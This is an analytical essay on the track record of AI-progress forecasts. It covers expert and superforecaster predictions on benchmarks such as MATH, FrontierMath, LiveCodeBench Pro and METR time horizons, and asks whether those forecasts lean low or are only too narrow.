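Yudkowsky could gain about eight times as much as Christiano because he gave more probability to the outcome both men thought unlikely. By the same measure, he would gain 2.8 bits against the tournament's superforecasters from the gold in July 2025, since his 16% is seven times their 2.3%. Christiano would gain 1.8 bits against them and be nearly level with the AI experts, who gave 8.6%. The superforecasters gave the lowest probability even though they could revise it until October, by which time Minerva had made fast progress in mathematics look more likely.

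The three forecasts had different terms. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he would concede only if developers had built the system before the contest and it solved enough problems completely within the contestants' time limit of 4.5 hours a day. Yudkowsky's forecast was about whether the ability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano said he would have given about 10% if developers could try the 2025 problems until the end of that year, so differences like these explain little of the gap between 2.3% and 16%.

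After the July 2025 result, one commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought Yudkowsky had come close to winning but that the result didn't yet meet the bet's terms. One event can't show who forecasts AI better. Yudkowsky had also chosen this question because he strongly disagreed with Christiano on it, and even he thought gold was less likely than not.

Christiano's own assessment is more useful for judging upper ranges. Before the 2025 contest, he wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected over four years. He also thought he had overestimated how hard tasks were in a field he knew well, and that wanting to be consistent with his earlier statements had kept his estimate down. The outcome was hard to predict even when the contest was much closer. Google DeepMind announced a silver-medal result in July 2024, yet the market was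 at 45% at one point before the gold.

### Climate technology and simple rules

In the same tournament, both groups overestimated progress on two technologies outside AI. Green hydrogen, which producers make with renewable electricity, cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

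The participants therefore didn't underestimate technological progress in general. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have done better partly because they were optimistic about their own field, and not only because they knew more about it. This explanation is tentative because it rests on two climate questions and the tournament had only nine climate experts.

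Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly.

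A forecaster in July 2022 who predicted no change on MATH would have said 50.3% for 2024, which was far too low. Extending the trend Steinhardt had calculated, a rise of 2.9 points a month, would have taken the score to 100% by the end of 2023. If the 2024 record was 94.8%, that forecast, capped at 100%, would have been about five points too high, while the AI experts' median of 80% was about 15 points too low. If the record was nearer the 87% that the institute's figures suggest, the experts were closer. Extending the trend also gives no range, so it couldn't have replaced the experts' upper quantile.

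The superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the experts put it at 3%. The superforecasters did worse on four AI questions, but that alone is not a good reason to dismiss their estimate, because the institute found no clear link between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of existential risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views after months of argument.

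Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual forecasts, a much larger effect than being in one group or the other. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule. A median works well when people make different mistakes, because high guesses offset low ones, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares, such as the superforecasters' initial range for MATH.

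## Are expert forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 still too low?

Participants in the 2022 tournament gave their final answers before ChatGPT existed. Forecasters in 2025 and 2026 had seen three more years of fast progress, and some cited the MATH record when explaining their numbers. Their medians still look low on several questions, especially in programming and mathematics. But most questions are still open, and few published forecasts include a high quantile, so we can say more about the medians than the ranges.

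### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. They include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

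This group is much broader than the 32 AI specialists of 2022, but it is still not a random sample. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded, while employees of top AI labs made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who responded. The institute reweights the answers to correct for this, which hardly changes the results. The experts also spend less time on each question than the tournament's participants did. The median expert takes 44 minutes to complete a monthly survey of five or six questions, and the institute pays about $167 for each survey.

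When the answer is a number, participants usually enter their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and they can see the current record as they do. The institute awards prizes for accuracy, measured by a proper scoring rule.

The 75th percentile is a low upper quantile for safety planning, because even a well-calibrated forecaster should see one result in four above it. The institute also fits a curve to each person's three numbers. Planners could take a 90th percentile from that curve, but Murphy and colleagues warn that the curves may be less reliable in the tails.

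The published 75th percentile is the median of the experts' individual 75th percentiles, so it leaves out most of the disagreement between them. Across all questions, this disagreement accounts for about half of the total variation. For example, the median expert's middle range for the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 was 9–28%. When the institute pooled the experts' whole distributions, the range widened to about 7–35%.

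| Question | Median expert forecast | Upper quantile | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3), end of 2025 | 31% | 41.3% (75th percentile) | At least 29%, August 2025 |
| The same, end of 2027 | 55% | 70% (75th percentile) | Open |
| The same, end of 2030 | 75% | 93% (75th percentile) | Open |
| Hard competition programming (LiveCodeBench Pro), 2026 | 14% | Median only | At least 33%, soon after December 2025 |
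| The same, end of 2030 | 33% | Median only | At least 33% |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | Median only | 3 hours 6 minutes, May 2026 |
| Year AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | Median only | Parity claimed in July 2026, but disputed |

A benchmark's record score can't fall, so a forecast for 2030 is certain to be too low once the record passes it, but nobody can show that the forecast was too high until 2030. Most of the misses known by October 2026 would therefore be underestimates even if the panel were well calibrated.

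### Hard programming problems

The panel's clearest miss so far is on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark that continually adds new problems from programming contests so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the benchmark, the best model solved none of the hard problems on a single attempt without outside tools.

LEAP asked about the hard problems between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Later sets of problems may be harder, but the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher. The 2026 median was therefore at least 19 points too low, and GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 median about five years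 early.

The summary gives only medians, so we can't tell how far into the experts' upper ranges this result fell. Some forecasters were probably less surprised than others, since a quarter of the superforecasters gave median forecasts of at least 60% for 2030.

A reader objected that the set contained only 15 problems. When LEAP asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, but only two of those had not been solved by any model before. The reader concluded that AI had improved less than the jump in the record from one problem to five suggests.

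The objection has some merit. Each problem is worth 6.7 points, so the experts' 14% amounts to about two solved problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. If five such models tried independently, there is about a 22% chance that at least one would do so. GPT-5.2's score may therefore be partly due to luck, and its true success rate could plausibly be from 12% to 62%. But the experts were asked about the best published score, and a forecast of the best of many attempts at a short test should allow for a lucky one. The small number of problems is therefore a weak defence of the 14% forecast.

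### Research-level mathematics

FrontierMath consists of original, mostly unpublished problems written by mathematicians for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Tier 1 problems are about as hard as those in top undergraduate or olympiad contests, Tier 2 problems require serious graduate-level knowledge, and Tier 3 problems require a specialist. Epoch later added Tier 4, which has even harder problems that can take an expert weeks. The LEAP question covers only the first three tiers.

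When the experts answered in summer 2025, the record was 19%. Google's Gemini 2.5 raised it to 29% in August, and it was still 29% when Murphy and colleagues published their paper in November. The experts' median forecast of 31% for the end of 2025 can therefore have been at most two points too high. The 19% record leaves out the score of about 24% that OpenAI reported for its o3 model in December 2024, because the LEAP question uses the scores that Epoch reports.

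Murphy and colleagues also report that 23% of experts expected AI to saturate the benchmark by 2030, meaning that these experts' median forecasts were at least 90%. This is easy to misread as a 23% chance of saturation. The median expert's 75th percentile for 2030 was 93%, which implies a chance of slightly more than one in four that the score would exceed 90%.

In September 2026 the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. That score corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 Tier 4 problems that Epoch keeps private. The LEAP question is about different, easier problems, so the score doesn't settle it, though a system that solves almost all of the hardest problems would presumably do very well on the easier ones. Another LEAP question includes Tier 4, but only as one of several benchmarks whose scores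 the institute averages.

Errors in the original problems also complicate the comparison. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records a June 2026 revision that corrected 123 problems in the first three tiers and removed five. Those tiers originally had 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, so about 43% had some kind of error. LEAP's rules call for testing on the original set if Epoch changes the problems, with a panel of experts as the fallback. If the answer key was wrong for every faulty problem, a perfect mathematician would score only about 57% on that set. Many of the errors were probably less serious, but they could still make the question resolve well below AI systems' true ability.

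### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's 80% time horizon as the length of software task, in a human expert's working time, at which the model's success rate drops to 80%. LEAP's survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026 asked for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, but no upper quantiles. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

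That passed the public's median and nearly reached the other two with more than seven months left. The time horizon would have to double about every seven months to get from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December, which is close to its average pace since 2019. Starting from Mythos's level, it would pass 3.4 hours within a month at the same pace. The medians are therefore very likely too low if METR can still take reliable measurements. METR published newer figures in June, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't consider them robust.

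Respondents to the same survey also forecast when the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. If the horizon doubled every seven months from the experts' own forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. Their 2030 date makes sense only if they expected progress to slow sharply or doubted that METR could measure horizons that long.

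Such doubts would be reasonable. Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, explains the difficulty in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). In February, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them instead of timing them. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time. When a model can do most of the longest tasks, METR has few left that can distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one.

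Harder tasks would help only for a while, because time horizon may stop being a meaningful measure. People can usually split a month-long project into smaller jobs, but they can't usefully split an hour of debugging. Cotra suggests that agents able to do 80-hour tasks reliably might handle much larger projects by dividing up the work, which would suddenly make their time horizon very long. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

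### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published a median forecast in Planned Obsolescence that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, up from just under five hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours, and her 80th was around 40 hours, which she expected to be too long for METR to measure accurately. Extending the old trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median because progress might have sped up.

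By 5 March, seven weeks after making the forecast, she thought it was much too conservative and guessed that the true figure at the end of the year would be over 100 hours. That is at about the 99th percentile of her January forecast, based on a smooth curve through its median and 80th percentile (drawn on a logarithmic scale because the figure keeps doubling).

Cotra's March figure is still a guess. In May METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The result is already above Cotra's 20th percentile, but we may never know whether it passed her 80th. An upper quantile can't be scored if it is higher than the test can measure, so anyone who asks for one should check the test's range first.

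Cotra's previous forecasts gave her no reason to expect faster progress on benchmarks. In December 2024 she forecast 2025 scores for a survey by AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that most of the survey's median forecasts were about right. Hers were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, on which o3 raised the record from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered. She also forecast that AI companies' revenue would be about $17 billion a year, far below the actual $30.5 billion, though the starting figure that the survey gave her may have been too low.

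Cotra's broadest benchmark forecast for 2026 looks fairly accurate so far. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from several dozen benchmarks into one number. Cotra expected the top score to rise from 154 to 169 over the year, but gave no quantiles. Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September, only slightly higher than a steady rise to 169 would have reached by then.

Cotra estimated that an index of 169 corresponds to about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, although she expected the actual score to be nearer 80%. The median LEAP expert had forecast 55% for a year later, the end of 2027, with a 75th percentile of 70%. Astra is also better at mathematics than its overall score suggests, with 170 on Epoch's mathematics-only index. If Cotra's conversion still roughly holds after the June corrections, the best systems probably already score above 70%, and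 the experts' whole middle range for the end of 2027 is too low.

Cotra had also chosen an easier and a harder task in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. On 13 August she scored them herself in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

| Field | Easier task (80%) | In August | Harder task (20%) | In August |
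|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at a complex new game | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a longer film of festival standard | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
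| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper worthy of a top journal | Ambiguous |

She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of completed tasks doesn't show that on its own. If her probabilities were right and success was equally likely at any time of year, she should have expected about three of the easier tasks and fewer than one of the harder ones to be done by mid-August. Three were done or probably done, and one harder task was in dispute.

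Her impression that progress is fast comes mostly from mathematics, where several systems got full marks at the olympiad in July and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions. The last item is ambiguous only because AI may not yet write well enough to explain its own proofs in a paper. Progress in logistics and video was roughly on schedule. She also notes that she picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

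### Matching the superforecasters

LEAP also asked its panel when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench asks AI systems and people for the probabilities of real events. It scores each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model tested, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and the superforecasters scored 0.081.

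Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes the panel's median forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026. Superforecasters expected AI to beat the superforecaster benchmark by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033. Five months later, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system was from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time.

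The institute lists several reasons for caution. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so it relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. The results are also more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters' accuracy than exceeding it, and the LEAP question was about when AI would beat them.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It argues that the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, although they do better in teams that discuss and revise. It also objects that many of the questions can be answered from sports or climate databases. On questions taken from prediction markets, an AI system may just copy the market price. GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

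Independent evidence supports the complaint about copying but gives the superforecasters little support. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had beaten the market price they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. However, *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters were still ahead of the bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus.

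Good Judgment has the better case on whether AI forecasts as well as superforecasters at their best. But LEAP's forecasts were about when AI would beat the fixed 2024 score, and for that 2030 looks late and even 2028 may be late. The panel knew about most of the weaknesses in the comparison. Many forecasters wrote that the design favoured AI, and one pointed out that if enough systems were tested, a system would eventually pass by luck. Both are reasons to expect an early date. The institute plans to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026, which should make the comparison fairer.

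### A virology test that AI had already passed

In the institute's 2025 study of AI and biological risk, forecasters expected AI to take years to reach a certain result on a virology test, although models had reportedly reached it already.

Wider ranges couldn't have fixed this, because a range of future dates gives no probability to the past. Someone needed to run the test on the latest models before surveying the forecasters. Such a check goes out of date quickly. On the LiveCodeBench Pro and time-horizon questions, a new model changed the record during one survey and soon after the other. If a company had chosen a high score on the virology test as its signal to add protections, it would have believed it had years to prepare when it was already late, although such a score doesn't prove that a model could help someone cause an outbreak.

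## Do forecasts lean low, or are they only too narrow?

Most of the misses so far have been underestimates. This may be because forecasters tend to expect too little from AI, or because people write more about forecasts that were too low. One way to find out is to count every result in sets of questions that were fixed in advance. On such sets, forecasts of benchmark scores have usually been somewhat too low, while forecasts of computing power and numbers of research papers have been too high. Many of the ranges were also too narrow, whether the forecasts were too low or too high.

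### The 2025 survey

From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the questions, and Epoch AI later analysed the results. Most respondents heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group was more likely than most to overestimate progress.

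| Benchmark | Best score in the survey's materials | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
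| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

(On RE-Bench, the code that a system starts with scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1.)

Four of the five results were above the median forecast, but two of those were almost exactly on it. The only large miss was on Cybench, partly because AI Digest told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. If respondents had known this and expected the same improvement, their median would have been about 72%, halving the miss. Epoch AI suggests that the rest of the miss arose because some respondents didn't extend the trend and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

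On average, 81% of the intervals for the five benchmarks contained the result, almost exactly what good calibration requires. But the 684 intervals were forecasts of only five results. High coverage on one benchmark mostly means that the result landed where many people expected it. If everyone had given a range of 55% to 65% for a benchmark and the score had been 60%, coverage would have been 100%, even if ranges that narrow usually miss the result.

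The intervals were also optional. Fewer than four in ten of the people who answered a benchmark question gave a valid interval, and they may have been the more careful respondents. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. If it calculated coverage from the lower figure, the true coverage for OSWorld is probably below 86%.

The ranges did worse outside the benchmarks. Only 58% of the 80% intervals for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contained the result. The median forecast was $16 billion a year, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey again gave an outdated starting figure, $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but applying the median forecast's growth to the correct figure gives only about $22 billion.

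### FrontierMath before and after o3

The 40% forecast for FrontierMath, which looks like one of the best in the table, combines two groups who expected very different scores. OpenAI announced o3's score of about 24% while the survey was open. Respondents who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast near 10% for the end of 2025, which o3 exceeded a year early. Those who answered afterwards gave a median near 50%, about ten points too high.

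The survey had 138 forecasters before the announcement and 275 after it, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped run the survey. If AI Digest had closed the survey a few weeks earlier, its FrontierMath forecast would have been about 30 points too low, nearly as bad as Hypermind's first forecast for MATH.

The later group probably gave too much weight to one result, from OpenAI's own test of o3. The survey question resolved on Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored at most about 18.7%. Metaculus forecasters had made a similar but smaller error after Minerva's jump on MATH.

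By summer 2025, forecasts of the same number were too low again. The result, 40.7%, was only just inside the LEAP experts' middle range. In October, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* gave a 57% chance to a score of 35% or less, and the result fell at about the 74th percentile of their forecast. Over about a year, forecasts went from far too low to somewhat too high to somewhat too low. How far off they were, and in which direction, depended heavily on which result people had seen last.

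### OpenAI's risk ratings

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gave its own models. The median respondent saw a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance of the same rise for models acting autonomously. For help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the question was whether the rating would rise from medium to high, and the median was only 30%. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. (OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion.)

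With those probabilities, all three events would happen about 12% of the time if they were independent, and at most 30% of the time if they were as closely linked as possible. This is weak evidence that the forecasts were too low. The weapons question is also doubtful, because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues then expected to leave the question unresolved. Still, the respondents' reasoning seems to have been wrong on the point most relevant to safety. Many doubted that a model could meaningfully help people without expert knowledge, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 could.

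### Questions on Metaculus

The survey covered only one year. A longer record comes from questions about AI that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and Javier Prieto analysed those 69 for Open Philanthropy (2023). He calculated the outcome percentile for each, reversing the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress.

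Over all 69 questions, he found no evidence that forecasts leaned either way. But when he separated the questions by subject, he found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of papers on various topics. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that error. The differences between benchmarks and the other subjects were statistically significant, although the difference from economic measures was less clear. Pooling the questions had hidden these errors, much as the separate errors of Hamill's three students almost vanished when he pooled their forecasts.

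Prieto suggests that AI may advance surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind. But he sees problems with that explanation. The computing questions were largely about a list of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and aren't used to train AI. The number of papers published in a six-month period may depend on when conferences are held. So overestimates on such questions are only weak evidence that forecasters expected too much from AI itself.

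The analysis also contains evidence that the ranges were too narrow. When a result fell below the forecasters' median, it was more likely than not to fall below their 10th percentile too. With calibrated forecasts, only one in five such results would.

This seems to conflict with the finding of no overall bias, but that finding rests on a weak test. Prieto used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the cumulative share of results with an even spread. With 69 results and the usual 5% significance level, it detects a problem only if the two differ by about 16 percentage points somewhere. As many as 26% of the results could fall below the 10th percentile without being detected as a problem. If more than half of the results below the median fell that low, at least 17% of all results did. The true share was therefore probably between 17% and 26%, when it should have been about 10%.

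Prieto cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 other resolved questions, with similar results. Of its 16 numerical questions, eight showed faster progress than forecasters expected and eight showed slower progress, so the forecasts didn't lean either way. But only two of the 16 results fell inside the middle half of the forecast. If the questions were independent, calibrated forecasts would do that badly in only about one in 480 sets of 16 questions. The analysis also covered 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a given date. The forecasts implied that about 17 would, but only 11 did. This is weak evidence that people expected too much, though in some cases nobody seems to have attempted the development.

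Other analyses of Metaculus are less useful for this question because they measure overall accuracy. Metaculus staff found that on 88 numerical AI questions, the crowd clearly beat a forecast that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely. In reply to a reader, they added that the crowd had been overconfident on the questions it got most wrong, which isn't surprising, since a very bad miss nearly always looks overconfident. *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?* (Hobbhahn, 2022) found generally decent accuracy and calibration on 22 questions. Those questions fall into the same four subject groups as Prieto's, so the two analyses probably overlap.

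### A scenario that ran ahead of events

Some people who expect very fast progress have overestimated it. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then surpasses people at everything by the end of 2027. In early 2026 the group estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that actual progress on measurable quantities was roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

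That figure gives equal weight to each category of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, mainly because seven of them were about computing power, which grew nearly as fast as in the scenario. In a later update, the group put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, after removing some of the older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025.

The scenario predicted that the record on SWE-bench Verified would rise 13 points by mid-2025, from 72% to 85%, but it rose only 2.5 points, to 74.5%. The result for time horizons is ambiguous because the group's published graph contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as on that graph, but 104% as fast as in the model it was meant to show. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

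The speed-up of AI research from AI was also among the scenario's largest shortfalls, partly because its authors had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025. They made that estimate before METR published a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. They now think AI helped about as much at the end of 2025 as they had assumed it did at the start.

*AI 2027* had no upper quantile, so nobody can count how often results exceeded one. It is also of limited use here because a company planning protections might use a scenario like this as its fast case. Actual progress should usually stay below a fast case, and it did on most measures.

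### How surprising was the famous miss?

Hypermind's first round is the strongest single piece of evidence that forecasts lean low. Two of its four results, for MATH and MMLU, were above the 95th percentile. If the four were independent, the chance that a calibrated crowd would see at least two such results is

1 − 0.95⁴ − 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³ ≈ 1.4%

Now suppose that MATH and MMLU always move together, so that either both pass the 95th percentile or neither does. At least two results are then above it if that pair passes or, failing that, if both vision benchmarks do:

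0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05² ≈ 5.2%

The true chance is probably in between. If half of the surprises on one came with a surprise on the other, the chance would be about 3.2%.

These odds would be less impressive if many groups had run similar contests and we had heard only about the worst. With ten such contests, the chance of forecasts this bad in at least one is about 13% if MATH and MMLU are independent, and 42% if they always move together.

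However, counting the misses doesn't measure how large they were. Even if the forecasters' 95th percentile on MATH had been as high as 20%, the actual score of 50.3% would be more than eight standard deviations above their median on a bell curve. A miss that large would be surprising even if results on different benchmarks were linked or there were many contests. The upper tail of that forecast was much too thin, but we can't tell from one extreme miss whether forecasts for other benchmarks were also too low.

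Counting how many results were above the median forecast is a better test of whether forecasts lean low. Hypermind's first round, the 2022 tournament and the AI Digest survey together covered 12 benchmark scores. Ten results were above the median and two were below it, using the superforecasters' median for the tournament. If results were equally likely to fall on either side, there would be about a 1.9% chance of at least ten being above. Without RE-Bench and FrontierMath, where the survey's median was almost exactly right, eight of ten results were above, and the chance of at least that many is 5.5%.

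But the 12 results are not independent, because MATH and MMLU are each counted twice and better language models improved most of the other scores. If they amount to only six independent results, with five above the median, the chance of at least that many rises to 11%. The count suggests, but does not prove, that forecasts lean modestly towards too little progress. None of the 12 results is known to have fallen below the group's range. If the ranges were only too narrow, we would expect that to happen now and then.

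More measurements may not help much if they come from the same source. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collects 71 quantitative results about AI progress, 52 of them from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, based on the sum of the squares of each source's share, the collection is equivalent to 1.85 equally large sources. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative, all 52 results probably share that fault. Costa chose the 71 results for a particular analysis, so other collections may be less concentrated.

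### What the selection of questions can explain

People write forecasting questions about things they can score. Cotra acknowledges in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that this favours tasks that are easier for AI. Companies also often train their models for the same well-known benchmarks. Forecasts that lean low on benchmarks may therefore not lean low on messier kinds of work, where progress may be slower.

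This doesn't excuse the misses themselves, though, because contest organisers name the benchmark before anyone forecasts it. A forecaster who knows that companies will work hard on SWE-bench can raise her forecast, and some of the survey's respondents did.

Publicity is a more serious problem because people choose which forecasts to publicize after they know the results. One person predicted that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* lists the prediction as false, with a best score of 37.2%. That error is as large in percentage points as the one on MATH, but it is far less well known. Anyone could assemble a list of such overestimates, so complete sets of questions are better evidence than famous examples.

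Even a complete list of resolved date questions can make forecasters look too pessimistic about progress, because events that happen early are counted first. In the 2021 analysis that Prieto cites, six of the seven date questions that had resolved did so earlier than forecasters expected, but 34 others were still open. Forecasters had given five of the 41 events at least a 75% chance of happening by then, and only two of those five had happened.

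### Flawed tests and score limits

A test can change between the forecast and the result, and the result may cover only some of the test's tasks. The organisation behind OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of them depend on live websites. The RE-Bench result came from only five of its seven tasks. On Cybench, Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 tasks, and its model solved 32. Counting the missing task as a failure lowers the score only from 82% to 80%. The OSWorld changes could matter more, but nobody knows whether they made the test easier or harder for the leading models.

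A new version of a test can also widen the gaps between systems' scores. Costa compared seven systems on two versions of METR's time-horizon test. When one system's time horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one. With so few systems, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.6. Someone who correctly predicted growth on the old version could therefore find the new scores above her forecast, even though AI had improved as fast as she expected.

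Faulty tests may explain the survey's one overestimate. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported that the tests for at least 59.4% of them reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark, so a system that fixed every bug correctly might score only about 84%, below the survey's median forecast of 88%.

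This limit isn't strict. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it tested, and OpenAI's audit found that some of the problems were in models' training data, which can help models pass even a faulty test. Before the audit, Epoch AI had put the error rate at 5% to 10% and doubted that errors explained the result. The audit found more faulty problems than that, which makes errors a much more plausible explanation.

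A score can't exceed a forecaster's range if the top of that range is above such a limit. If her 90th percentile for SWE-bench Verified is 92%, but faulty problems keep every model below 88%, her record will show no miss on the high side even if she underestimated AI progress. FrontierMath may have had a similar problem. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models of the time could solve less than 70% of it, although that limit can rise as models improve.

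The format of a question can also hide a large miss. Manifold first offered traders a set of score ranges for FrontierMath, the highest of which was "30% to 100%". By January 2025 traders gave that range an 89% chance, and the market no longer showed whether they expected a score of 31% or 99%. Manifold replaced the market because AI had "already exceeded expectations".

Near the bottom of the scale, the problem is reversed. Since the MATH record was already about 7%, the 2022 forecast of 12.7% could have been too high by at most about six points, but too low by as much as 87. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will make her largest errors, measured in points, when the score lands above such a forecast. Measuring errors in percentiles avoids this, provided her distribution takes the lower limit into account.

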